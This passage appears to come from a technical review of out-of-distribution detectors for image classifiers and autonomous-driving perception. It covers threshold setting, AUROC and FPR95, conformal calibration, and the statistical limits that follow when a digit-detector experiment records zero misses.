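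The detector needs no further training for a new set of known classes. It averages the features of each class's examples into a prototype and compares a new image with every prototype. It then passes the similarities through a softmax and uses the highest value to measure how familiar the image is.

The softmax score depends only on the differences between an image's class similarities. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to one class and 0.6 to all the others therefore gets the same score as an image with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1, although the second image resembles no known class. Using the highest similarity as the score would distinguish the two images. The paper does not report a comparison of the two methods.

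Cappio Borlino and colleagues measured FPR95 with known inputs as positives, so the figures below are the percentages of novel images missed when 5% of known images are falsely flagged. Flagging images at random at that rate would miss 95% of novel ones. For the comparison, they measured the distance between an ordinary ImageNet classifier's features and the same kind of prototypes.

| Images | ReSeND | Ordinary classifier features |
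|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Paintings | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Textures | 85.9% | 89.2% |
| Sketches | 91.7% | 93.6% |

ReSeND did better in every row, but it still missed at least four in five novel images. None of the known or novel classes was an ImageNet-1K class, so the network could not have learned them there under their own labels, which made the test more demanding.

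The researchers also tested ReSeND on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, one of which served as the novel class. The known examples came from some styles and the test images from another, so the detector had to ignore the change of style. ReSeND missed 68.7% of novel images on average, compared with 80.0% for the best of seven existing methods. Those methods might have done as well with more training, but the researchers limited them to about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to match the time ReSeND needs for its predictions.

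The share missed also varied widely around the average, from 18.1% when the test images were photographs to 89.4% when they were sketches. When the known examples were all photographs and the test images were sketches, ReSeND missed 98.1%. SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled images, missed only 40.0% in that test, but 98.8% when the test images were cartoons. Because there was only one novel class, these differences may reflect how that class happens to look in each style.

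Novel classes are harder to detect when they closely resemble known ones. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) gives an example in which the known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10 and the detector was SSD+, then among the best available. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, SSD+ accepted 48 of the 100 test images of tigers as cats. For some pairs of known and novel datasets, the best AUROC values at the time were below 70%. The paper also lists pairs of single classes that another leading detector had trouble separating, including deer and horses. These detectors did much better on the usual tests, where the novel images look less like the known ones, so average results on those tests are a poor guide to how well a detector will reject a class like tigers.

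### Diffusion models and small objects

Several newer detectors use diffusion models, which the previous section introduced for ultrasound images. DiffGuard (Gao, Zhao, Hong and Xu, 2023) also checks for a semantic mismatch, using a pretrained diffusion model. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) measures the discrepancy in a network's deep representation rather than in how the images look. Both continue the move away from pixel error. However, a pretrained diffusion model may have been trained on images of the "novel" class and be able to generate them, a concern that did not arise in the digit experiment.

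*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) presents DOoD, a detector that computes a novelty score for every pixel. It trains a small diffusion model on semantic features of known images and does not generate images. Per-pixel scores suit street scenes because a motorcycle that fills 1% of the frame can get a high score that an average over the whole frame would obscure.

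Galesso and colleagues report that DOoD matched or exceeded the best existing detectors on the common road-scene tests without training on any sample outliers. They argue that these tests are narrow because road scenes vary little, and they built a benchmark with 150 known categories from indoor and outdoor images. Good results on roads alone cannot show that a method would work elsewhere, although a detector for vehicles may not need to handle such varied images.

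### Features from vision foundation models

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an autoencoder trained on one driving dataset learns features too poor to describe unfamiliar images. It instead takes features from a vision foundation model, a network already trained on a large and varied image collection. It tests four families: CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects described in text. The monitor uses only the image part of each network.

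It has three steps.

1. Run the driving system's own training images through the unchanged foundation model and record the features of each. The researchers used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.
2. Fit a model of how densely these features fill the feature space.
3. Compute the density at the features of each new image, and flag the image if the density is low.

One way to model the density is a Gaussian mixture,

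p(f) = π₁ N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K),

which describes the known features f as K clouds, each with its own centre μ, spread Σ and share π of the data. This avoids a weakness of the single average that Denouden and colleagues used, because a point midway between two groups no longer counts as typical.

The most successful model was a normalising flow. It learns a reversible function g that reshapes the known features into a standard bell curve, and computes

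p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J(f)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The second factor corrects for stretching and squeezing. With a single feature that averages 10 in the training images and has a standard deviation of 2, the function could be g(f) = (f − 10)/2, with a derivative of ½. The density is then about 0.2 at f = 10 and 0.00007 at f = 18, so an image with the second value would stand out clearly.

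Keser and colleagues tested novelty detection on two datasets. Lost and Found contains real photographs of road hazards. Bravo-Synobj contains Cityscapes images into which a generative model has painted unexpected objects. The table shows the share of novel images missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Lost and Found | Bravo-Synobj |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 97% | 97% |
| ODIN | 94% | 95% |
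| Distance to the nearest training features (KNN) | 78% | 91% |
| GradNorm, based on the network's gradients | 43% | 94% |
| ImageNet-trained network with a flow | 44% | 53% |
| CLIP with a Gaussian mixture | 23% | 53% |
| Grounding DINO with a flow | 16% | 2% |

The energy score and ODIN did no better than random flagging. They may have been at a disadvantage, because they were designed for classifiers that give one label per image, and Keser and colleagues ran the first four detectors in a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. The comparison with the ImageNet-trained network is fairer, because that network has the same type of architecture as the Grounding DINO version and also uses a flow. Changing only the pretraining reduced misses from 44% to 16% and from 53% to 2%.

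The density model was just as important as the features. With the same Grounding DINO features, comparing an image with the average training image missed 52% of the Lost and Found scenes and 82% of the painted ones, while a Gaussian mixture missed 32% and 58%.

#### What the detector may be responding to

The low miss rates do not establish that the monitor was responding to the objects. The Lost and Found photographs show similar conditions to the known images but come from a different collection, so the monitor may be responding partly to different streets or a different camera. The generative model painted objects into real Cityscapes scenes, but it may have left traces around them that the monitor could detect.

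Either explanation is possible because the same monitor is very sensitive to appearance. With Grounding DINO and a flow, it missed no images with dense artificial fog and 2% of real night scenes, but it missed 35% of scenes in real rain. Keser and colleagues wanted to detect both new objects and new conditions, so this sensitivity is intended. In a detector meant to find only unseen classes, the same sensitivity would cause false alarms at night.

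Two more tests would help separate the causes. One would be to run the monitor on hazard-free photographs of the Lost and Found roads. The other would be to paint ordinary cars into Cityscapes scenes with the same generative model and run the monitor on those. If the monitor flagged many of these images too, the hazards themselves would account for less of its success.

Selection may also have improved the best result, which was the most favourable on the test data among 95 combinations of 19 foundation model versions and five density methods. The smaller of the two Grounding DINO versions did equally well on Lost and Found but missed 20% of the painted scenes, ten times as many as the larger one.

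#### Objects that are new only to the driving system

A foundation model has probably been trained on images of many of the objects that count as novel in these tests. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Grounding DINO was trained to locate objects by name. Keser and colleagues chose models for which they found no leakage of test data, but a model can learn what a dog or a lost tyre looks like from other photographs.

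This knowledge helps a monitor. The driving system still has no class for the object, so the input is novel by the usual definition, but the monitor may detect it more easily because the monitor's features describe the object well. The results are weaker evidence about objects that are also new to the foundation model. The problem was harder for GANomaly and the highway autoencoders, which learned what was normal only from their own driving images. ReSeND also used a large outside collection, but the researchers kept that collection's classes out of the tests on single styles.

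#### Use as a warning of errors

Keser and colleagues also tested whether segmentation networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. They trained the networks on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. One network scored 43.6% on all the images, 44.7% without the least familiar quarter, and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter alone.

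The score is therefore related to errors in all three networks, but a realistic threshold has only a small effect. If the measure were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the first quarter of images rejected would have scored about 40%, not much worse than the rest. The measure rose by nearly six points only when the monitor rejected three out of four images. A vehicle that handed over control that often would rarely drive itself, and the network still made many errors on the remaining images.

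## Setting the threshold and comparing detectors

Lowering a detector's threshold reduces its misses and increases its false alarms. Comparing two detectors fairly therefore means setting both to the same false-alarm rate, which Rausch and colleagues did not do.

### Setting the threshold on held-out known images

A designer can set the false-alarm rate in advance because images of the known classes are available. They can measure the false-negative rate only afterwards, and separately for each kind of novel input they have collected.

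1. Before training, divide the known images into three parts: one to train the networks, one to set the threshold and one to check it.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α.
3. Train the detector and make no further changes to it.
4. Score the n images in the second part, sort the scores from low to high, and use the k-th score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate on the third part.
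6. Apply the same threshold to every group of novel inputs and report the share missed in each.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial images, gives the formula in the fourth step. Rausch and colleagues could have divided their 12,500 held-out digits into 10,000 for setting the threshold and 2,500 for checking it. For α = 1%, k would be 9,901, so 99 of the 10,000 images would score above the threshold, and about 25 of the other 2,500 should raise false alarms. With fewer than 99 images for setting the threshold, k is larger than n, and no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 1%.

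Humblot-Renaux and colleagues insist on a single threshold because nobody knows which kind of novel input will arrive next. They tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for CIFAR-10 classifiers. SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between images. The table shows the share of novel images each detector misses when it falsely flags 5% of known images.

| Novel images | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
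| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.9% | 5.0% |

ODIN would have looked like the better choice if the researchers had reported results only for the objects. Tuning ODIN's threshold for the house numbers to make its two error rates equal lowers misses there to 18.5% but raises false alarms to the same rate.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also let a designer set the threshold on a separate set of novel images that is not used in the final test. When the threshold was set on CIFAR-100, ODIN missed 17.0% of house numbers and falsely flagged 19.6% of known images. This method uses information that the six steps do not use, but its false-alarm rate depends on how difficult the chosen novel images are to detect.

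### Why a percentile of training errors can fail

Rausch and colleagues instead used the 99th percentile of the training errors, which are usually somewhat smaller than the errors on new images. Even a small difference can put well over 1% of new images above the threshold. Suppose the training errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.003, so that their 99th percentile is about 0.017. If the errors on new digits have the same spread but average 0.0128, about 8% of them exceed this threshold.

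Overfitting may have raised the semi-semantic detector's false-alarm rate from the nominal 1% to 8% in this way. The researchers could check in minutes by running the finished autoencoder on the 12,500 held-out digits and counting how many exceed the threshold. A share near 8% would point to overfitting, while a share near 1% would suggest another cause, such as an unusual sample of 100 digits or a threshold that differed from the one in the paper.

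*SENA*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, also derives thresholds from training images, for a monitor that rejects unreliable predictions. The researchers measure distances between the network's internal activations, and compare the distances among correctly classified training images with the distances from those images to misclassified ones. The threshold is the mean of the distances in the range where the two sets overlap, plus one standard deviation. This rule needs no novel examples and adapts to each class, but it does not aim at a particular false-alarm rate. When the researchers blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the test images, the monitor rejected many correct predictions.

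The threshold can also be wrong if the held-out images include unnoticed novel ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination usually makes a detector flag too few inputs. In the example with 10,000 held-out digits, 99 scores lie above the threshold. If 50 of those belong to novel images, only 49 known images exceed it. The real false-alarm rate is then about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%, and the detector misses more novel inputs than it would at 1%. If the unnoticed novel images score lower than known ones, the threshold is set too low and false alarms increase.

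### The five digit detectors compared

The table gives the preprint's counts for all five detectors, per 100 images in each group.

| Detector | Known digits flagged | Withheld digits missed | Letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 | 14 | 69 |
| Naive | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| Narrow latent layer only | 2 | 57 | 0 |
| Semi-semantic | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fully semantic | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Across the four detectors that use an autoencoder, misses on withheld digits fall from 83 to 57, 8 and 0, while false alarms rise from 0 to 2, 8 and 20. Gradually lowering the threshold of a single detector would produce the same kind of pattern, so the published counts cannot show whether one of these detectors is better than another or only stricter.

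The researchers did not set every adjustable detector to the same false-alarm rate on held-out digits and then count each one's misses. The fully semantic detector has no threshold on its comparison of labels, so the others would have to match its 20% rate. The researchers already had the necessary scores when they ran the experiment and would not have needed to retrain anything.

A simple model gives a rough idea of what they might have found. Assume that some rescaling of a detector's scores turns those of known digits into a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of withheld digits into a bell curve with mean d and the same standard deviation. For a threshold t,

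false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t) and false-negative rate = Φ(t − d),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. One pair of error rates determines d, which measures how well the detector separates the two groups whatever its threshold. For the semi-semantic detector, 8% false alarms give t = 1.41, and 8% misses give d = 2.81. The model then predicts its misses at other false-alarm rates. The naive detector raised no false alarms, so its row uses the nominal rate of 1%.

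| Detector | d | Predicted misses at 3% false alarms | At 8% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.37 | 69 | 51 | 30 |
| Narrow latent layer only | 1.88 | 50 | 32 | 15 |
| Semi-semantic | 2.81 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Confidence | 2.96 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

If the model is roughly right, the semi-semantic detector is better than the naive one, which would still miss 51 withheld digits at a false-alarm rate of 8%. The further improvement from 8 misses to none looks much less impressive, because the semi-semantic detector would miss only about two with the same 20 false alarms.

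These numbers are predictions, each based on a single pair of counts from small samples, and the real scores may also be distributed differently. For the naive detector to match the semi-semantic one, 75 of the 83 withheld digits it missed would need errors in the narrow range just below its threshold, where only about eight of the 100 known digits lie. That seems unlikely, but a histogram of the errors would show whether it is the case.

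### Flagging an input when either detector does

The study also did not test an obvious baseline, a combined detector that flags an input when either the naive or the confidence detector flags it. Combining them makes sense because the two detectors fail on opposite groups.

Because Rausch and colleagues used the same dataset for all the detectors, we can use the published counts to work out the most errors this combination could have made on it. It would have missed no letters, because the naive detector caught them all. It would have missed at most 14 withheld digits, and fewer if the naive detector caught any of the 14 that the confidence detector missed. It would have raised at most three false alarms, since the naive detector raised none.

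| Detector | Known digits flagged | Withheld digits missed | Letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either naive or confidence | at most 3 | at most 14 | 0 |
| Semi-semantic | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fully semantic | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The headline drop from 83% to 0% compares the fully semantic detector with the naive detector alone. Compared with the naive and confidence detectors combined, the fully semantic detector catches at most 14 more withheld digits and raises at least 17 more false alarms. Raising the confidence cut-off above 0.99 would make the combination stricter. Based on the model, the confidence detector alone would then miss about six withheld digits at 8% false alarms and two at 20%, while the naive detector would still catch the letters.

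The combination uses the same types of network as the fully semantic detector and runs the classifier once instead of twice. Its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, so setting each detector to 0.5% on held-out images keeps the total at or below 1%. It will still miss a novel input that the autoencoder copies well and the classifier labels with confidence.

### AUROC and the choice of operating point

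Researchers usually report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. To compute it, they move the threshold through its whole range, plot the share of novel inputs caught against the false-alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

AUROC averages performance over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no application could tolerate. Two imaginary detectors, both with an AUROC of 90%, show how much performance can differ at tolerable rates. Detector A, from the earlier FPR95 example, separates 80% of novel inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. Detector B follows the bell-curve model with d = 1.81.

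| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| Novel inputs missed at 5% false alarms | 19% | 43% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of novel inputs | 75% | 43% |

Detector A is better for a system that can tolerate few false alarms, and B is better for one that has to catch nearly all novel inputs. AUROC does not distinguish them. In a real case, ODIN had a respectable AUROC of 89.9% on images of house numbers but missed half of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

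#### NovelCraft

In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that the detector with the highest AUROC was not the best at a threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs. They recorded what an artificial agent saw while it built a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. In some runs they added an object that was not in the detectors' training data, such as a jukebox or a block of explosives. They scored only images in which the new object filled at least 1% of the pixels.

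The table shows AUROC and the share of normal images each detector flagged when it caught 95% of novel ones.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| NDCC, distance to the nearest known class | 74.5% | 90.7% |
| ODIN | 70.5% | 100% |
| Autoencoder | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 58.4% | 90.3% |
| Deep ensemble, five classifiers averaged | 55.4% | 100% |

NDCC has the highest AUROC, but the plain autoencoder raises fewer false alarms at this threshold. The one-class support vector machine also raises slightly fewer than NDCC, although its AUROC is 16 points lower. None of them would be usable in practice, since even the autoencoder flags more than three quarters of normal images.

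The ranking changes again when avoiding false alarms is the priority. Feeney and colleagues set a second threshold at which 80% of flags were correct. At that threshold, the deep ensemble, which ranked last by AUROC, caught more novel images than any other detector, though only 2.9% of them. They had tuned the novelty detectors for AUROC on a separate set of novel objects, so tuning for a particular threshold might have changed both rankings.

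In a second experiment, detectors judged whole runs of the game instead of single images. An autoencoder that used the images and a network that used the game's internal data had almost the same AUROC, 81.6% and 81.5%. At thresholds that caught 95% of novel runs, the autoencoder falsely flagged 69% of normal runs and the other network 88%. The autoencoder also needed about five images on average to detect a novelty, and the other network about ten. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, also found that the best detector can differ depending on whether detectors are compared by AUROC, false alarms or delay. It recommends deciding which of these matters most before choosing a detector.

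#### Summary scores that include the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, for scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false-alarm rate and the false-negative rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so lower values are better. If all known images score 0.49 and all novel ones score 0.51, AUROC is 100%, but only thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 separate them, and AUTC is 0.49. If the scores are instead 0.1 and 0.9, AUROC is still 100%, but AUTC falls to 0.1.

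A wider gap between scores improves AUTC, but AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching scores of 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.1 and 0.9 improves it, even though a suitably adjusted threshold would still flag the same images. Choosing a detector by AUTC can also lead to the wrong choice for a particular use. On tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 26.4% against 33.6%, but missed more than three times as many images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

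### False alarms when novel inputs are rare

AUROC also does not account for how often novel inputs occur. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers usually test on equal numbers of known and novel inputs and warns that AUROC can be misleading when the proportions differ.

If a share π of all inputs is novel, and a detector catches a share c of them with a false-alarm rate f, the share of its flags that are correct is

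πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel. If we take the fully semantic detector's results (c = 100%, f = 20%) at face value, then in a million inputs it would catch all 1,000 novel ones and raise 199,800 false alarms, so about one flag in 200 would be correct. Even with perfect detection, f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. People who ignore the flags can miss novel inputs that the detector correctly identified. An automatic response avoids that problem, but a vehicle that slows down for every fifth image would hardly be usable.

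The choice of detector depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the novel inputs all resemble the withheld digits, replacing the either-detector combination with the fully semantic detector would prevent at most 140 misses per million inputs and add about 170,000 false alarms, or at least 1,200 for each miss prevented. The replacement is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 1,200 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may be true if the miss could kill a pedestrian and the false alarm only slows the car, but not if the false alarm causes emergency braking on a highway.

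### Conformal calibration

The six-step procedure is a simple form of conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns any novelty score into a decision with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that assigns each input a p-value. For scores that are higher on novel inputs, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

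The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. For example, if four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as x, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5/1,000, so the detector flags x at α = 1%.

The method works because, if x is a known image drawn in the same way as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of n + 1 scores. The chance that it lands in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%, however well or badly the score detects novel images. This argument fails for training errors because the network was fitted to the training images and not to x.

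#### An average guarantee

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might draw. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between sets, using about 530,000 spare photographs of house numbers. The researchers divided these into 53 calibration sets of n = 10,000, set a threshold on each for a false-alarm rate of α = 10%, and estimated the real rate from the remaining photographs. The rates varied around 10% as the theory predicts, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

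The variation matters more with fewer images. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 1%, the real rate exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of calibration sets. A designer who draws such a set will get too many false alarms for as long as the detector uses that threshold.

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which keeps the real false-alarm rate below the target for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for the stricter p-value limit this requires. With 1,000 calibration images, a 1% target and 90% confidence, the threshold moves from the tenth-highest calibration score to the sixth-highest. The detector then flags about 0.6% of known images on average, so it may miss more novel ones.

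Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to published benchmarks. AUROC fell by about one or two percentage points when they required 99% confidence that the measured false-alarm rates were not too low. The best detector on such benchmarks often leads by only a fraction of a point, so some rankings may be due only to the choice of test images.

#### Changing conditions and the share of false flags

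The guarantee applies only while known inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A detector calibrated on daytime roads may flag far more than 1% of ordinary roads at night. *A Few Large Shifts* recommends recalibrating with known data from the new conditions. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that instead learns how much weight to give each past score as the data drift.

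A 1% false-alarm rate also doesn't mean that only 1% of flags are false. Bates and colleagues show that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values can control the average share of false flags in a batch. For m inputs and a tolerated share q, the procedure sorts the p-values from low to high, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most iq/m, and flags the inputs with the i lowest p-values.

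The procedure requires very small p-values when novel inputs are rare. For a batch of 1,000 inputs with q = 10%, flagging a single input requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration images. The procedure also can't flag anything until the whole batch is available, so it is better suited to selecting recorded scenes for retraining than to making decisions on the road.

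#### Misses remain uncontrolled

Conformal calibration does not limit the false-negative rate. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same guarantee as a good one. At α = 1%, it would flag about 1% of known inputs and miss about 99% of novel ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) calibrates its novelty score to a tolerable false-alarm rate in this way, but needs further assumptions to analyse the false-negative rate.

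## What a count of zero false negatives proves

The fully semantic detector missed none of the 100 images of withheld digits. A detector that misses 2% of such images would still have a 13% chance of the same result, so zero misses do not show that the true miss rate is zero. How high that rate could be depends on everything the researchers sampled, which includes the 100 images, the three digits they withheld, and the one set of networks they trained.

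### The highest miss rate that fits zero misses

Suppose a detector misses each novel image with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector misses none of 100 novel inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false negative rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such 100-input tests would end without a miss.

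Because 0.05 is close to e⁻³, the limit is roughly 3/n for all but small tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. For 20 patients, it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%. Some statisticians use 0.025 instead of 0.05, as in *single event*, a note on a University of York website. This raises the limit for 100 images to 3.6%.

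The more familiar standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate, is not useful here because it equals zero when r is zero. That would suggest that testing 100 images had left no uncertainty about the true rate. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a study records no adverse events, and recommends the exact binomial calculation above.

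Zero misses in 100 images is still good evidence of a low miss rate on images of these three digits. At the semi-semantic detector's rate of 8%, a test of 100 images would end without a miss only about once in 4,200 attempts. But a safety case may require a much lower limit than 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a miss. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. If the detector misses one image, supporting the same claim would take about 4,740 trials.

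Rausch and colleagues could have run a test of that size with almost no extra effort. The MNIST collection has 70,000 images, about 7,000 of each digit, and the networks had not trained on any 2s, 3s or 5s. If the detector had flagged all of those roughly 21,000 images, the limit would have fallen to 0.014%.

### Images, classes and splits

More images of 2s, 3s and 5s would show little about how the detector handles any other symbol. Detection results for images of the same class tend to be correlated, so 100 images from three classes are not 100 independent trials of how it handles new classes.

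Suppose a detector catches every image from 90% of new classes and misses every image from the other 10%. If a test uses 100 images, each from a different random class, the chance that the detector misses none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the 100 images come from only three random classes, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%.

If n is the number of classes instead, the same formula limits the share of classes in which the detector misses at least one test image. We can also count each way of dividing the digits into known and withheld as a trial, but then n is 1 because only one division was tested.

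| What counts as a trial | Trials, all successful | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| An image of any withheld digit | 100 | 3.0% of such images missed |
| An image of one particular withheld digit | about 33 | 8.7% of such images missed |
| A novel class, digit or letter | 12 | 22% of further classes fail |
| A withheld digit class | 3 | 63% of further classes fail |
| A split of the ten digits | 1 | 95% of splits fail |

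A test would need 59 novel classes without a failure to lower the limit for classes to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

#### The assumption of a random draw

These limits for classes hold only if the tested classes are a random sample of the ones the system will encounter. Rausch and colleagues chose the three digits at random, but only from the ten digits, and any deployed system will encounter novelties other than digits. The nine letters were simply A through J, except E, taken from an existing collection.

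The letters may also count as fewer than nine trials. If the detector catches them all because printed fonts look different from handwriting, they count as only one trial, a success at recognising a style. Three digits and one style make four trials instead of twelve, which raises the limit from 22% to 53%.

Drawing a random sample is even harder for driving, because nobody has a list of everything a car might encounter. Developers test with the objects they think of and can photograph, and the ones they overlook are likely to be missing from both the training set and the test set. The sample would also have to include each class in proportion to how often it occurs in traffic.

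Even a large number of successes on one kind of novelty can be useless for predicting results on another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, tested detectors on datasets from a single field, such as medical or satellite images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that compared images using a pretrained network's features missed 0.9% of images from other fields but 79.7% of images from unseen classes within the same field.

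#### The group's own reproduction

In their acknowledgements, Rausch et al. describe their colleague Yunsu Cho's reproduction as an independent validation. The reproduction makes a simple mistake less likely. It could also have narrowed the limits, but they give no separate counts for her runs and do not say whether she retrained the networks, drew new images or withheld other digits.

If she drew 100 new images, retrained everything, and again found no misses, the limit for images would fall from about 3% to 1.5%. The limit for digit classes would stay at 63%, because repeating the experiment as published means withholding the same three digits.

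### How much results vary between classes and training runs

The limits show how much variation a test could have overlooked. Several studies have measured how much there actually is.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared the error from sampling images with the differences between sets of novel images. It built a new test set from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K, which should all show known classes. An earlier relabelling project had failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators checked each of these, joined by a third on disputed cases, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the list. Someone had once mistaken each of the 655 images for a known class, so they are unusually hard.

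For one strong classifier, the researchers took the best of 21 detectors on each test set and measured the share of novel images it missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. This miss rate ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on the new set. They also drew random subsets of 655 images from the other test sets. Between subsets of the same test set, the miss rate had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, whereas the spread between test sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. Adding images to one of these sets would therefore remove only the smaller source of uncertainty.

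The new set also comes closer than most to sampling by class, since its 655 images cover 522 classes. If a detector failed on a few classes, many images of the others would not mask those failures.

#### Splits and seeds

A seed is the number that determines a computer's random choices, such as a network's initial values and the order of its training images. In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) trained classifiers on five splits of the MNIST digits, with 100 seeds per split, and used the confidence detector. Its AUROC differed between splits, as they expected, but it also varied significantly between seeds on the same split.

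Studies usually use five random splits. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), for instance, follows an established protocol that averages results over five trials, each with six known and four novel digits. According to the formula, a detector that missed nothing in five randomly drawn splits could still fail on up to 45% of splits. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports standard deviations over five splits, with the largest on Tiny ImageNet, its most difficult dataset.

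Kirchheim and colleagues tested whether five splits are enough to identify the best detector. They ran five detectors through 1,000 random simulations on each of several sets of colour images. They then repeatedly drew five trials per detector, to mimic a typical published comparison, and recorded the winner. ODIN was usually the most likely to win, but temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant, and OpenMax, which adds a class for "other", also won often. On Tiny ImageNet, every detector, including the plain confidence detector, won more than 15% of the comparisons by one of the measures. A published ranking based on five splits may therefore depend heavily on chance.

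More recent detectors still vary with the seed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports average AUROCs from 92.1% to 94.5% for one detector trained with five seeds, and calls this robust. In the bell-curve model used earlier to compare the digit detectors, though, those two values correspond to missing 36% and 27% of novel images at 5% false alarms. The classifier's accuracy on known images had a standard deviation of 0.13 points, compared with 0.85 for the AUROC, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable detection.

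The variation also depends on the known classes. *DUO* (2026) tests a detector based on diffusion models. The standard deviation over five seeds was 0.04 points when the known images were faces and 1.7 points when they came from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

### Choosing a design by its test results

All the limits so far assume that the researchers chose the detector before they saw the test results. Rausch and colleagues do not describe using separate novel classes to choose the layer sizes, and they introduced the label comparison only after pixel errors failed to separate the withheld digits from the known ones.

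Trying many designs makes a zero easier to obtain. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of missing none of 100 images. If 20 such detectors make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them scores zero is 62%. To allow for a choice among m designs, one can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/m:

p = 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n).

With 100 images, the corrected limit is 5.8% for 20 designs and 9.4% for 1,000. The correction is hard to apply to the digit study because the paper does not say how many designs the researchers tried. They also appear to have chosen the layer sizes using the semi-semantic detector's results and then reused the network for the fully semantic detector, so the selection may have favoured the fully semantic detector only indirectly.

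The final test of the detector needs classes other than 2, 3 and 5. The chosen layer sizes may happen to suit those three digits, and that advantage would carry over to new images of them, so testing on such images would not remove the bias completely.

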